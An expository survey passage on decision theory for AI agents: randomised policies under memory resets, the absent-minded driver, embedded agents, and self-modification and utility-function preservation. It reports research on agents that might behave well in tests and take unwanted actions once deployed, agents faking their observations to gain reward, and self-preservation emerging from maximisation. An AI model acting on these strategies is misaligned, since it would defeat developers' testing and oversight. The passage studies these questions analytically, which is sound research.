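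A deterministic agent with a reliable clock escapes the trap. It plays 0 at step 2 and 1 from then on, and earns a reward at every step from step 3. One protected bit of memory, initially 0, is enough. When the agent reads "no reward" and the bit is 0, it plays 0 and sets the bit to 1. When the bit is 1, it plays 1.

The agent has to choose its action at random at each step. Choosing a deterministic policy at random before the first step still earns 0, because every deterministic policy earns 0 in this environment.

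Ordinary computer-generated random numbers may not count as fresh draws. A program usually produces them by applying a fixed formula to a stored number, which it updates each time. If the environment resets the stored number along with the rest of the memory, the agent gets the same "random" action at every step. If the environment cannot reach the stored number, the agent can use it as a protected record and escape the trap without randomness.

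Orseau and Ring exclude such generators by definition. They call a policy stochastic only if no deterministic algorithm can compute its choices and running the same agent and environment twice may produce different actions. The proof needs only that the agent's action can vary between steps at which its memory is the same. Unlike the deterministic agent, the stochastic agent in the theorem therefore receives something new at every step that the environment did not write and cannot erase. More computation does not make up for this, because it only processes the input the agent already has.

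### Policies without memory

The paper compares its theorem with earlier results on partially observable problems, in which an agent sees only part of its environment's state. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, studied agents that choose each action using only the current observation. They deliberately left out memory because reconstructing the hidden state from past observations takes a lot of computation and data.

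Their example has two states that look identical to the agent. In each state, one of two actions pays 1 and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action costs 1 and leaves it where it is. The action that pays in one state is the one that costs in the other. A deterministic agent always takes the same action, so it gains 1 at most once and then loses 1 at every step. If each step counts nine-tenths as much as the one before, the policies have these values:

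| Policy | Total value |
|---|---|
| Best deterministic policy without memory | −8 |
| Tossing a fair coin at each step | 0 |
| Alternating between the actions, starting with the wrong one | 8 |
| Seeing the true state | 10 |

Singh and colleagues note that the alternating policy requires the agent to remember how much time has passed. A clock provides this information in Theorem 3. When the agent sees the true state, some deterministic policy is always optimal. In Theorem 3, the hidden part of the state is the agent's own action at step 2, which the environment stores but the agent does not.

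In this example, the coin stops the agent from repeating the same mistake forever, but it doesn't replace the missing information. *Learning Policies with External Memory* reports that memoryless policies can still do fairly well in many partly observed problems. Finding the best one is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

### The absent-minded driver

Game theorists know the effect from an example in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997). A man in a bar is planning his trip home along a motorway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), and the second leads home (payoff 4). If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel (payoff 1). The exits look alike, and at each one he cannot remember whether he has already passed another.

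He has two fixed plans. If he always exits, he takes the first exit and gets 0. If he always continues, he gets 1. No fixed plan takes him home, because he would have to act differently at two places he cannot tell apart. If he continues with probability $c$ at each exit, his expected payoff is

$$4c(1-c) + c^2 = 4c - 3c^2$$

Tossing a coin at each exit gives 1.25. The best choice is $c = 2/3$, which gives 4/3. Tossing one coin in the bar to choose between the two fixed plans gives 0.5, and changing the odds can't raise this above 1.

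Randomness helps because of the term $c^2$. If a driver could meet each situation only once, his expected payoff would be linear in each probability he chose, so its maximum would lie at 0 or 1. When the same situation recurs, the probability is multiplied by itself, and the payoff can peak between 0 and 1. Piccione and Rubinstein call the inability to distinguish two moments on the same path "absentmindedness". They credit John Isbell with proving in 1957 that random choice can be strictly better only in problems with this feature. For any problem with absentmindedness, payoffs can also be chosen so that random choice beats every fixed plan.

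Forgetting alone therefore doesn't make randomness useful. If an environment scrambled the agent's memory at every step but never restored an earlier memory state, a deterministic policy would still be among the best. Theorem 3 works because the agent's memory is identical at steps 2 and 3.

The driver's story also raises the question of whether an agent would stick to a random policy once it started to act. Suppose he plans to continue with probability 2/3 and, like a thirding agent, counts every visit to an exit. At any exit he should be 60% sure that it is the first, since $1/(1+\tfrac{2}{3}) = 0.6$. Piccione and Rubinstein calculate that if he reconsiders there, and applies his new choice to any later exit as well, he will prefer to continue with probability 1/3. They regard this as a paradox, because he has learned nothing new and his preferences have not changed.

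Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that planning and acting involve different considerations but are not inconsistent. The conflict disappears if the driver makes the assumption that suits thirding, that his choice at this exit leaves his choice at the other one unchanged. Exiting is then worth $0.4 \times 4 = 1.6$. Continuing is worth an expected $\tfrac{1}{3}\times 4 + \tfrac{2}{3}\times 1 = 2$ from the first exit and 1 from the second, or $0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 1 = 1.6$ overall. The two actions are equally good, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. An agent that reasoned this way would likewise have no reason to abandon the probabilities that Orseau and Ring's designer chose before the first step.

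*A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* argues that theorists should not describe decision problems so that the same situation can occur twice on one path. The driver's two visits would then count as separate decisions. One could likewise treat each step of an agent whose memory the environment resets as a separate agent, but these agents would all run the same program on the same memory, so the designer would still have to give them all the same policy.

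### Why one draw at the start is not enough

Game theory distinguishes two ways of acting at random. A player with a "mixed strategy" picks a complete plan at random before the game and follows it to the end, while a player with a "behaviour strategy" makes a new random choice at each decision. In 1953 Harold Kuhn proved that if a player has perfect recall, meaning they always remember what they have known and done, they can replace any strategy of one kind with one of the other without changing the probability of any course of play.

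A lecture by Strass (2026), in *Games with Missing Information*, gives a short proof that shows where memory comes in. Suppose a player first chooses L or R and later A or B. His mixed strategy is to play L and then B with probability 2/5, and R and then A with probability 3/5. To imitate it with fresh draws, he first draws L with probability 2/5. At the second decision he asks how likely each move is under the mixed strategy, given what he has done so far. After L the answer is B for certain, and after R it is A for certain. In general, if $h$ is the sequence of his own earlier decisions, he should make move $m$ with probability

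$$\sigma(m \mid h) = \frac{P(h \text{ followed by } m)}{P(h)}$$

Multiplying these fractions along a course of play cancels everything except the probability of the whole sequence under the mixed strategy. But the player can use the formula only if he knows $h$. If he has forgotten whether he played L or R, he must use the same probabilities for A and B after either move. He will then sometimes play L followed by A, or R followed by B, which the mixed strategy never does.

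Maschler, Solan and Zamir (2013) point out in *Behavior strategies and Kuhn's Theorem* that the equivalence can also fail in the other direction. The driver who tosses a coin at every exit gets home a quarter of the time, while no lottery over his fixed plans ever gets him home. Theorem 3 is a failure of this second kind. Orseau and Ring write that it is reminiscent of the need for mixed strategies in games played only once. The comparison is loose, because a mixed strategy in the strict sense is a single random choice of one fixed plan, and no fixed plan earns anything in their environment.

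### How much randomness can recover

*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde et al., 2024) measures how much an agent loses by forgetting, even when it randomises optimally. The value of recall is the agent's best payoff with perfect memory divided by its best payoff without it. For the absent-minded driver, this ratio is $4 \div \tfrac{4}{3} = 3$. In the setting of Theorem 3, it gets arbitrarily close to 1 in the long run, because a stochastic agent can average almost the full reward.

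Random action can still do much worse than action guided by memory. In an example from Berker and colleagues, a player called Lenny must choose L in the first half of $n$ rounds and R in the second half, but his memory is wiped after every round. Any mistake ends the game with nothing. Lenny can do no better than toss a fair coin each round, which succeeds with probability $2^{-n}$, or about one in a thousand for ten rounds. This is better than a deterministic Lenny, who never succeeds, but a player who could count the rounds would always succeed.

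*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same mathematics to testing AI systems. A developer may test an AI agent in simulations before deploying it, and the agent may be unable to tell a test from deployment or remember earlier tests. Suppose that in deployment the agent gets 10 for an action its developer does not want and 1 for the intended action, and that taking the unwanted action in a test ends the process with a payoff of 0. With one test, a deterministic policy gives the agent at most 1. If the agent instead takes the intended action with probability $g$, its expected payoff is $g(10 - 9g)$, which peaks at about 2.78 when $g = 5/9$. With $n$ tests, the expected payoff is $g^n(10 - 9g)$, and when there are nine or more tests, the agent does best by always taking the intended action.

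A clock would change this, since the agent could behave well during the tests and take the unwanted action afterwards. Without one, the agent's forgetfulness protects the developer. It can also benefit the agent, as Berker and colleagues show with an investment program that offers a free trial. If the program cannot tell whether the trial is over, it risks being caught if it cheats, so customers can trust it. If it could remember, it would cheat as soon as the trial ended, and customers who foresaw this would stay away, leaving both sides worse off.

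Forgetting also makes planning harder. Finding the best random policy means maximising a polynomial, as in the driver's case, and Tewolde and colleagues note that every polynomial of this kind corresponds to some decision problem with imperfect recall. Maximising such polynomials is NP-hard in general. A commercial solver that guarantees the best answer finished on only 28% of 61 test problems. Faster methods usually found policies that no single change of action would improve, though such policies can be far from the best. So a forgetful agent can use a lot of computation to find the right probabilities, even though computation cannot replace the random draws.

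### Whether our universe requires random action

Orseau and Ring write that stochastic policies are fundamentally necessary in certain universes, "perhaps our own". They later infer from Theorem 3 that the optimal agent cannot be deterministic. The theorem alone does not establish this, because their optimal agent has to do well on average over all environments, some of which penalise random action.

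A mirror image of the original environment gives a reward only when the action is the same as at step 2. An agent that always plays 0 earns a reward there at every step from step 3, while a coin-tosser earns one only half the time. An agent with two actions might consider only these two environments possible, give the original one a probability of $w$, and care about its long-run average reward. Its expected average from always playing 0 is then $1-w$. The policy from the earlier calculation, with $p$ close to 1, earns almost 1 in the original environment and about 1/2 in the mirror image, so its expected average is about $w + (1-w)/2$. That is higher only if $w$ is above 1/3. Below that, the deterministic policy is the best one available.

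The two environments differ by a single comparison, so a prior that favours short programs should give them similar weights. At equal weights, the random policy scores about 0.75, against 0.5 for a deterministic one. This supports Orseau and Ring's conclusion, but a proof would also have to account for all the other environments. Orseau stated the claim more cautiously in 2013, telling Muehlhauser that deterministic policies cannot always be optimal.

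Whether the real world resembles their environment depends on how often an agent finds itself in exactly the same memory state and needs to act differently. For a single robot this should be rare, because its clock and sensor readings keep changing. It is more plausible for a program that runs in many copies. In 2023, Tewolde and colleagues gave the example of a recommendation system installed on many phones that cannot communicate for a day. If every copy follows the same fixed rule, all users see the same content and the system learns very little, whereas choosing at random lets it try many things at once. But the copies could also choose different content without randomness, by using their phones' serial numbers.

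If our universe is deterministic, no agent in it can be stochastic in Orseau and Ring's sense, because an exact rerun of the universe would reproduce every choice the agent made. Such an agent could still earn rewards in an environment like theirs if its choices depended on something the reset did not affect, such as electrical noise in a circuit.

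## 2012: When the environment runs the agent, efficient code becomes a condition of survival

In every model so far, a computer outside the environment has run the agent's program instantly. Orseau and Ring removed this computer in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, the companion to their paper on memory. They started with two older definitions of the best agent, one that ignores the resources computing uses and one that accounts for them, and changed them in stages until the environment itself ran the agent.

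### Intelligence with and without a time limit

Shane Legg used the ingredients of AIXI to give every agent a score. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formal definition is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

Here $V^{\pi}_{\nu}$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$, and $2^{-K(\nu)}$ is AIXI's prior weight for that environment. The sum covers every computable environment whose total reward cannot exceed 1. This bound keeps the values finite, so the measure needs no horizon function.

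The weights favour generalists. A specialist that earns the full reward of 1 in only one environment, with a complexity of 20 bits, and nothing elsewhere scores about one millionth. An agent that earns only 0.1 in an environment of 5 bits scores 0.003. *Universal Intelligence* therefore rates the chess computer Deep Blue very low. AIXI has the highest possible score because it maximises this sum. An agent that acts at random scores low because it exploits no regularity in its environment. In Legg's measure every agent has an intact record of the past, so the measure includes nothing like the trap in which coin-tossing beats all deterministic agents.

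This measure does not penalise computation, so its top scorer would never finish choosing its first action. Russell and Subramanian had already proposed judging programs by how well they do on a particular machine, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). A chess program that searches every line of play to the end will find the best move, but it may take $10^{50}$ times too long. Under tournament rules it loses on time, so a program that searches less can play better.

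In their definition, a machine $M$ runs the agent's program for one short time step, perhaps a hundredth of a second, and then acts. If the program has not reached a decision, the machine takes a default action and the computation continues in the next step. In Orseau and Ring's notation, the bounded-optimal program is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi^M} \sum_{q} p(q)\, u\big(h(\pi, q)\big)$$

where $\Pi^M$ is the set of programs that $M$ can run, $p(q)$ is the probability of environment $q$, and $h(\pi,q)$ is the history that results when $\pi$ runs in $q$. Some program always satisfies this definition, because a finite memory holds only finitely many programs. For a computer with 8 megabytes there are $2^{67{,}108{,}864}$ of them. Russell and Subramanian joke that they are not yet ready to announce which of these is best at chess.

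They do solve a simpler problem. Suppose an agent has three procedures for making a decision. The first takes 2 seconds and yields a decision worth 0.2, the second takes 5 seconds and yields 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds and yields 0.7. If the agent knows its deadline, it should run the best procedure that finishes in time. If the deadline is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10 seconds, the third procedure finishes in time with probability 0.3 and has an expected value of $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$, while the second has an expected value of $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$.

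| Deadline | Best procedure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | first | 0.20 |
| 6 seconds | second | 0.50 |
| 10 seconds | third | 0.70 |
| Unknown, between 0 and 10 seconds | second | 0.25 |

Running several procedures in turn does no better than 0.25 in the last case. An agent that does not know how long it has should therefore give up some quality for speed.

### A self-modifying agent with limited time and memory

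Orseau and Ring merged the two definitions. They kept Legg's full range of environments, weighted by a universal prior, and gave the agent Russell and Subramanian's limits: $\tilde t$ steps of computation per turn and $\tilde l$ bits of memory for its code and everything it remembers. At each turn the current program $\pi_t$ reads the latest observation and outputs an action and the program that will run next. Its value is

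$$V(\pi_t, ao_{<t}) = \sum_{\langle a_t, \pi_{t+1}\rangle} \pi_t(\langle a_t, \pi_{t+1}\rangle \mid o_{t-1}) \sum_{o_t} \rho(o_t \mid ao_{<t}a_t)\Big[\gamma_t\, u(ao_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{t+1}, ao_{1:t})\Big]$$

The first sum averages over the program's possible outputs, since it may act at random, and the second averages over the environment's possible responses. The best agent is the initial program $\pi_1$ with the highest value.

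The agent no longer receives its whole history at every turn. It can remember an observation only by writing it into its next program, so learning is a form of self-modification. The agent also has more reason to rewrite itself than one with an oracle, because it now has to imitate a better program within $\tilde t$ steps and $\tilde l$ bits, and useless code takes up space that it could use for memories.

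No algorithm can find the best initial program in general, because the equation averages over a universal prior. But the program itself is computable, since it has to fit within the limits, so the agent could run on a real computer if somebody wrote the program.

### When the environment can replace the next program

The merged model still protects the agent's memory from the environment. Orseau and Ring's next agent, the space-embedded agent, keeps its code and memory in the environment. For this step they bring back the oracle and set the time and memory limits aside. As in the 2011 survival model, the current program $\pi_t$ only proposes a successor $\pi'$, and the environment returns the program $\pi_{t+1}$ that runs next. If $h$ is the sequence of earlier programs and proposals, the value is

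$$V(\pi_t, h) = \sum_{\pi'} \pi_t(\pi') \sum_{\pi_{t+1}} \rho(\pi_{t+1} \mid h\,\pi_t\,\pi')\Big[\gamma_t\, u(h\,\pi_t\,\pi'\,\pi_{t+1}) + V(\pi_{t+1}, h\,\pi_t\,\pi')\Big]$$

The equation no longer contains actions or observations. When a camera records an image, the environment writes it into the agent's memory, and the image becomes part of the difference between $\pi'$ and $\pi_{t+1}$. A hacker's edit to the agent's code enters the equation in the same way. To move an arm, the agent writes the command into $\pi'$, where the environment can read it.

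A space-embedded agent can therefore make predictions about its own code, for example that its owners will install a new sensor or a faster program next week. According to Orseau and Ring, neither AIXI nor the Gödel machine can do this even in principle. A designer could let outsiders submit new code to a Gödel machine along with a proof that it is better, but the machine would have to verify the proof before adopting the code.

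Moving the code into the environment also means that no agent can do at least as well as every other agent in every environment. For each agent $\pi$ there is an environment that gives $\pi$ a reward of 0 at every step and gives every other agent 1. Orseau and Ring state this without proof, but such an environment is easy to construct. It compares the agent's initial code with a stored copy of $\pi$'s code and sets the reward for all steps according to the result. It must keep a record of which program the agent started as, or $\pi$ could avoid the zero reward by rewriting itself. No such environment is possible in the standard model, because the environment there receives only actions and so cannot distinguish two programs that act alike.

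*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) notes that even in the standard model, AIXI is not asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. It fails there because it stops exploring. Exploration does not help in an environment that is hostile to one particular agent, because the agent may work out exactly what is happening and still receive no reward.

Pareto optimality, a weaker standard, doesn't help either. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. For any two agents, each gets 1 in the environment hostile to the other, where the other gets 0, so neither does at least as well as the other everywhere. Every agent is therefore Pareto optimal, including one that does nothing.

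The best agent can then only be defined as the one that does best on average under a given prior $\rho$. If the prior favours short programs, an environment hostile to a particular agent has little effect on that agent's average, because the environment's program has to contain a description of the agent. If the agent's code has a complexity of 1,000 bits, the environment's weight is roughly $2^{-1000}$. But under a prior that put most of its weight on that environment, the same agent would be one of the worst, so an agent can only be called the best relative to a stated prior.

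### When the environment also does the computing

The space-embedded agent still has an oracle that finishes any computation before the environment's next step. Orseau and Ring's last model, the space-time-embedded agent, removes this oracle. They suggest picturing the environment as a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes, with the agent stored on one of the tapes. The machine uses this tape like any other, and the environment performs all of the agent's computation by following its own rules.

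The environment's rules now cover both the agent's proposal and the environment's reply, so the two sums collapse into one:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde l}} V(\pi_1)$$

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\Big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\Big]$$

The formula selects the setting of the first $\tilde l$ bits with the highest expected future value. Orseau explained the problem to Muehlhauser by asking what the best initial contents would be for a block of memory on a computer or robot in a realistic world.

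There is no longer a time limit, because the environment determines how much computation the agent gets. The agent can change this amount by acting on the machine that runs it, perhaps by adding a processor. The length limit, $\tilde l$, applies only to the initial program. Without it, the best program might be infinitely long, since an agent that knows nothing about its world could always benefit from another bit of preparation. Orseau and Ring interpret $\tilde l$ as the number of bits that programmers are willing to write. After the first step, the agent can grow to any size that the environment allows.

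AIXI's equation contains a maximum at every step, where the agent picks its best action. Orseau and Ring's equation has only one maximum, over the initial program. After that, the environment's rules determine what happens to the bits. Orseau and Ring point out that the programmers who set the initial bits make the only real choice, and that these programmers are also part of the environment.

### Why survival and efficiency follow from maximisation

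The final equation has no term for survival or speed, but it favours programs that survive because a destroyed agent usually earns no further utility. Suppose one program earns 0.9 per step and has a 1% chance of being destroyed after each step, while another earns 0.5 and has a 0.1% chance. Neither earns anything after it is destroyed, and all steps up to the horizon count equally.

| Steps that count | Value of the risky program | Value of the cautious program |
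|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.6 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 90 | 316 |

Over 1,000 steps, the cautious program is worth three and a half times as much as the risky one, although it earns only slightly more than half as much per step. Over 10 steps, the risky program is worth more. The argument for survival therefore depends on how much the future counts. Unlike the 2011 result about reward-seekers, it does not require a delusion box.

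Orseau and Ring's argument is close to Omohundro's, which holds that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to protect itself. But Omohundro assumed a machine that judges changes by its own goal, whereas in Orseau and Ring's equation the utility function need not appear anywhere in the program. The optimal program could therefore be one that avoids every danger by reflex, without representing what it is protecting. Russell and Subramanian likewise treat utility as external to the agent, using it to state the designer's problem.

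The same maximisation leads to efficient code, because the environment keeps changing while the agent computes. In the merged model, a program that finishes in half of its $\tilde t$ steps has no advantage over one that uses them all. The embedded agent does not take turns with its environment, so it can use every step it saves to act or think about something else. Russell and Subramanian quote the economist Herbert Simon, who wanted to study systems in which "effectiveness in computation is one of the most important weapons of survival".

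Both conclusions have exceptions. If the world changes only when the agent acts, as in chess without a clock, slow code is no disadvantage. Rewriting code also takes time, so an agent that expects trouble soon may do better to keep its slow program. Under some utility functions, the agent does best by ending itself. If utility is 1 whenever the agent's computer is idle, for example, the best program halts immediately. Orseau and Ring's equation continues to count utility after the agent is gone, so an agent may also sacrifice itself for something that outlasts it. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) found that a universal agent whose goal is reward may seek or avoid its own death depending on the scale of its rewards.

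### A heart among gliders

Orseau and Ring illustrate the equation with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update at once by the same fixed rule. The best-known example is John Conway's Game of Life, which Martin Gardner introduced to the public in *Scientific American* in October 1970, according to Wikipedia's *Conway's Game of Life*. Each cell is live or dead. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. The Game of Life can simulate any computer, so in principle it can run any program.

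The agent starts as a square of cells set by the designer, 100 by 100 when $\tilde l = 10{,}000$. The cells around it may be in any state. The square contains a pattern that Orseau and Ring call the agent's heart. Utility is 1 while the heart is intact and 0 afterwards. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart if they hit it. The best initial square maximises the expected number of steps its heart survives.

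Orseau and Ring give no figures, but a made-up case shows why speed matters. A glider moves one cell diagonally every four generations, so one that starts 40 diagonal cells away reaches the heart after about 160 generations. If the agent knows about the glider from the start, a program that works out a response in 100 generations leaves about 60 to move the heart or block the glider's path, while one that needs 200 is still computing when the glider hits.

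Even this overstates the time the agent has to act. A cell in the Game of Life depends only on its immediate neighbours, so no signal can travel more than one cell per generation. A warning from 40 cells away takes at least 40 generations to arrive, which leaves the faster program at most 20 generations to act.

The quality of the response also matters. Suppose the slow program's response works 99% of the time and the fast program's 60%, and the slow program could rewrite itself to run in 90 generations without becoming less reliable.

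| Program | Generations to respond | Chance of surviving one glider | Chance of surviving ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast but unreliable | 100 | 0.60 | 0.006 |
| Slow program after rewriting | 90 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The slow program benefits most from a rewrite, but it has to finish before the first glider arrives. If the rewrite takes 300 generations, a program that starts when the glider is 40 cells away will not survive to use the result. An agent might do better to begin as the fast program and improve its responses between gliders.

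Orseau and Ring suggest, but do not show, that the agent may have to learn about its surroundings and react in sophisticated and intelligent ways. The Game of Life also contains small stationary patterns, called eaters, that can absorb a glider and then return to their original shape. If gliders came from only a few directions, a ring of eaters might protect the heart better than any computation. Under the equation, intelligence is an advantage only in environments where simpler defences fail.

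### Where the agent ends and its world begins

The designer knows which cells belong to the agent at the start, but this boundary may change. The heart may drift out of its original square, or the agent may spread into cells that were once its surroundings. If the utility function depended only on the original square, it would count an agent that had moved away to escape a glider as dead. Orseau and Ring therefore allow $\pi_t$ to stand for the whole environment after the first step, in which case it is the utility function's input and no longer the agent's code.

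Utility can then depend on anything in the world. One of the paper's examples is the number of live cells on the entire grid. The best starting square for this utility might be a pattern that keeps producing live cells without computing anything like a decision, and it would be the optimal agent under the same equation.

Some critics complained that the framework had lost the essential feature of an agent, which is that it deals with inputs and outputs. In his interview with Muehlhauser, Orseau acknowledged that the framework covers even stones, which ignore their inputs and output a constant value, but he replied that the real world has no fixed boundary around an agent either. He asked how anyone could identify an artificial intelligence as a single entity if it can duplicate itself and spread over many computers and robots.

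The reply is a good defence of the framework's realism, but it leaves open whether such a general framework can explain anything about intelligence. Wyeth and Hutter raised this doubt in 2025. They accept that the most extreme version seems to capture all the problems that arise when an agent is part of its world, but they are not convinced that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

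A second complaint was that the framework is too difficult to use. Orseau answered, "don't blame the framework, blame the real world". He and Ring had not tried to make theorems easy to prove or algorithms easy to write. He thought the framework probably had little relevance to applied machine learning, but valued it as a reminder of what textbook models leave out.

Part of the difficulty, however, comes from the choice of prior. AIXI's program always runs on the same ideal computer, whatever the environment, but here the environment is the computer, and a universal prior includes environments with every possible set of rules. A string of 10,000 bits that forms a clever program under one set of rules is meaningless under almost all the others, so no initial program can do well on average unless $\rho$ already contains a good deal of information about the machine. Orseau and Ring recommend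 adding everything people know about the world to $\rho$, but concede that they greatly lack insight into what $\rho$ should be.

In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) get a stronger result by making more assumptions. Their environment can run any program, and the next state of each part depends only on nearby parts, as in the Game of Life. The agent is an automaton that the environment simulates in a limited region. They prove that if the automaton's input cells are the only outside cells that can affect its internal state within a certain number of steps, it is equivalent to an ordinary agent that receives observations from a partly hidden world and sends back actions. So a single computation can contain a boundary between agent and world if it is laid out in the right way.

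This environment is always bigger than any agent in it, and Lewandowski and colleagues ask what such an agent should do with its limited capacity. They propose that it should seek "interactivity", which is high when its future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past experience. An agent that stops learning falls short of this goal. When they tested neural networks on a task based on interactivity, standard deep networks had trouble sustaining it, while simpler linear networks achieved more of it as they grew. These results concern one particular goal, so they are less general than Orseau and Ring's equation, which accepts any utility function.

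The boundary also matters for deciding when an agent has died. In the heart example, the designer specifies what has to survive. *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, by Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, instead derives the conditions under which the glider can survive from the way the pattern maintains itself, so nobody has to pick out a vital part. This is harder to do for an agent that rewrites its own code, since it may replace every part of the pattern that its designer set up and still do what it was built to do.

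Threats can also come from inside the agent. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes Emmy, an agent who is part of her world, unlike the agents that AIXI models well. While solving a problem, Emmy may intentionally or unintentionally start subprograms that are themselves optimisers. If they become powerful and have other goals, they endanger hers. A space-time-embedded agent that makes itself faster by delegating work runs the same risk. Its equation includes such subprograms among the bits that the environment runs and does not represent them separately.

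Orseau and Ring leave open whether an agent's identity over time depends on its initial program, its utility function or its horizon function. *Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents* examines a practical version of the question, whether an artificial intelligence should copy or transfer itself to new hardware. The embedded equation can rank these options without settling which of the resulting programs is the original, because it compares only the expected utility of the futures in which the agent copies itself, moves or stays where it is.

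## 2011 to 2020: Which changes to itself a rational agent chooses

In Orseau and Ring's last model, nobody chooses anything after the programmers set the initial bits. Other theorists returned to agents whose code the environment cannot alter and worked out which changes such an agent would make to itself. It could get full utility without achieving anything, either by faking the observations from which it computes its utility or by replacing its utility function. Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin considered both changes in *Model-based Utility Functions*, his reply to the two 2011 papers.

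### Utility computed from a model of the world

Three of Orseau and Ring's agents use the delusion box because their utility depends only on their observations. Hibbard noticed that people's judgements can also depend on their beliefs about things they can't see. While he was writing, his dogs were out of sight, but he was content about them because he believed they were resting in the kitchen. He proposed that an agent should likewise infer a model of its environment from its past actions and observations, and then compute its utility from the state of the modelled environment.

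The model is the single program that best explains the history $h$:

$$\lambda(h) = \arg\max_q P(h \mid q)\, w_q$$

This program may behave randomly and may pass through internal states that the agent never observes. Let $z$ be a possible sequence of those states, and $u_\lambda(h,z)$ the utility of that sequence. The utility of the history is then an average over what may really have happened:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, \lambda(h))\; u_\lambda(h,z)$$

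The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has a model, so the function must contain a description that the agent can later match to something in the model. Hibbard's example is "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise".

In one of his two worked examples, the environment has a variable $s$ that is either true or false. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new value at random. At each step the agent guesses the next value of $s$ and gets utility 1 if the guess is right. The agent normally observes $s$, but it also has a switch that replaces the observation with a value it chooses.

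1. During a training period the agent experiments with the switch. When it turns the switch on for a step or two and then off again, the observation goes back to its earlier value. Something other than the observation must have stored that value, so the agent's model comes to include $s$ as a separate variable.
2. The agent then adopts its permanent utility function, which refers to "the environment variable that is observed". In the model, this description fits $s$.
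3. With the switch off, the agent is right at three steps out of four, when $s$ does not change, and half the time at the fourth. Its average utility is $(3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875$.
4. With the switch always on, it never sees $s$ and averages 0.5.

The agent therefore leaves the switch off. If its utility depended on the observation instead of on $s$, it could set the observation to match its guess every time and average a utility of 1.

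The example rules out permanent self-deception but not occasional use of the switch. The agent needs to see $s$ only once after each change, and loses nothing by leaving the switch on for the other three steps. Hibbard points out that in a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model gains nothing from further observation. He gives no proof for any broad class of agents. His method also fails if nothing in the learned model fits the designer's description, or if several things do. It therefore cannot work in every environment, though he expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write usable descriptions.

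### A proof that the agent keeps its utility function

An agent that does not fake its observations might still switch to a utility function that would make faking worthwhile. Hibbard considered a self-modifying agent like the one of 2011, which outputs an action together with the policy it will use next. He replaced the general horizon function with a constant factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. If policy $\pi$ responds to history $h$ with action $a'$ and next policy $\pi'$, its value is

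$$v(\pi, h) = u(h) + \gamma\, v(\pi', ha')$$

where $v(\pi', ha')$ is an average over the possible next observations. The optimal agent $\pi^*$ outputs the action and next policy with the highest value. Hibbard proved that it always outputs itself as the next policy, on these assumptions:

- The environment can neither read nor write the agent's program.
- The factor $\gamma$ stays constant.
- The agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement, so it keeps $\pi^*$ if there is a tie.

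His book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* adds that the agent needs enough computing power to calculate the values.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after some history, switching to another policy $\pi'$ were strictly better than keeping $\pi^*$. Then $\pi'$ would have a higher value than $\pi^*$ after some possible next observation. The utility at that moment is the same under both policies, so the advantage would have to come from what $\pi'$ outputs next. But $\pi^*$ outputs the best action and policy available, and the output of $\pi'$ is among the options, so $\pi'$ cannot have a higher value.

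A new utility function would produce a new policy, so the agent does not change its utility function either. It can still learn, because its design makes it revise its model automatically as the history grows, even though it cannot use its present model to show that a different one would predict better. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* explains that an agent can learn what to value in a similar way. In Daniel Dewey's 2011 proposal, an agent has a pool of candidate utility functions and updates their probabilities as it gains experience. The weighted sum $\sum_u P(u \mid h)\,u(h)$ is a fixed function of the history, so the agent does not need to replace it.

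### Three ways of valuing the future

Hibbard's proof shows that an optimal agent can choose not to modify itself. It does not rule out other agents that are equally optimal under the same equation but ruin themselves when options tie. Everitt and colleagues addressed this gap in 2016 and found that the agent's behaviour depends on how its designer defines the value of the future.

Everitt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of self-modification. In policy modification, the agent outputs a pair $a_t = (\check a_t, \pi_{t+1})$, where $\check a_t$ is its action in the world and $\pi_{t+1}$ is the policy it will use at the next step. In utility modification, it outputs $(\check a_t, u_{t+1})$ and at the next step acts optimally for the new utility function. Ordinary learning is neither, because a policy already specifies an action for every possible history. They also assume modification-independence,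 meaning that the environment responds only to $\check a_t$ and that no utility function assigns value to a modification itself.

Let $h_k$ be the history up to and including step $k$. At step $t$, the agent can judge an action at a present or future step $k$ in three ways:

| Agent | Value of taking $a_k$ after $h_{k-1}$ |
|---|---|
| Hedonistic | $\mathbb{E}\big[u_{k+1}(h_k) + \gamma V^{\pi}(h_k)\big]$ |
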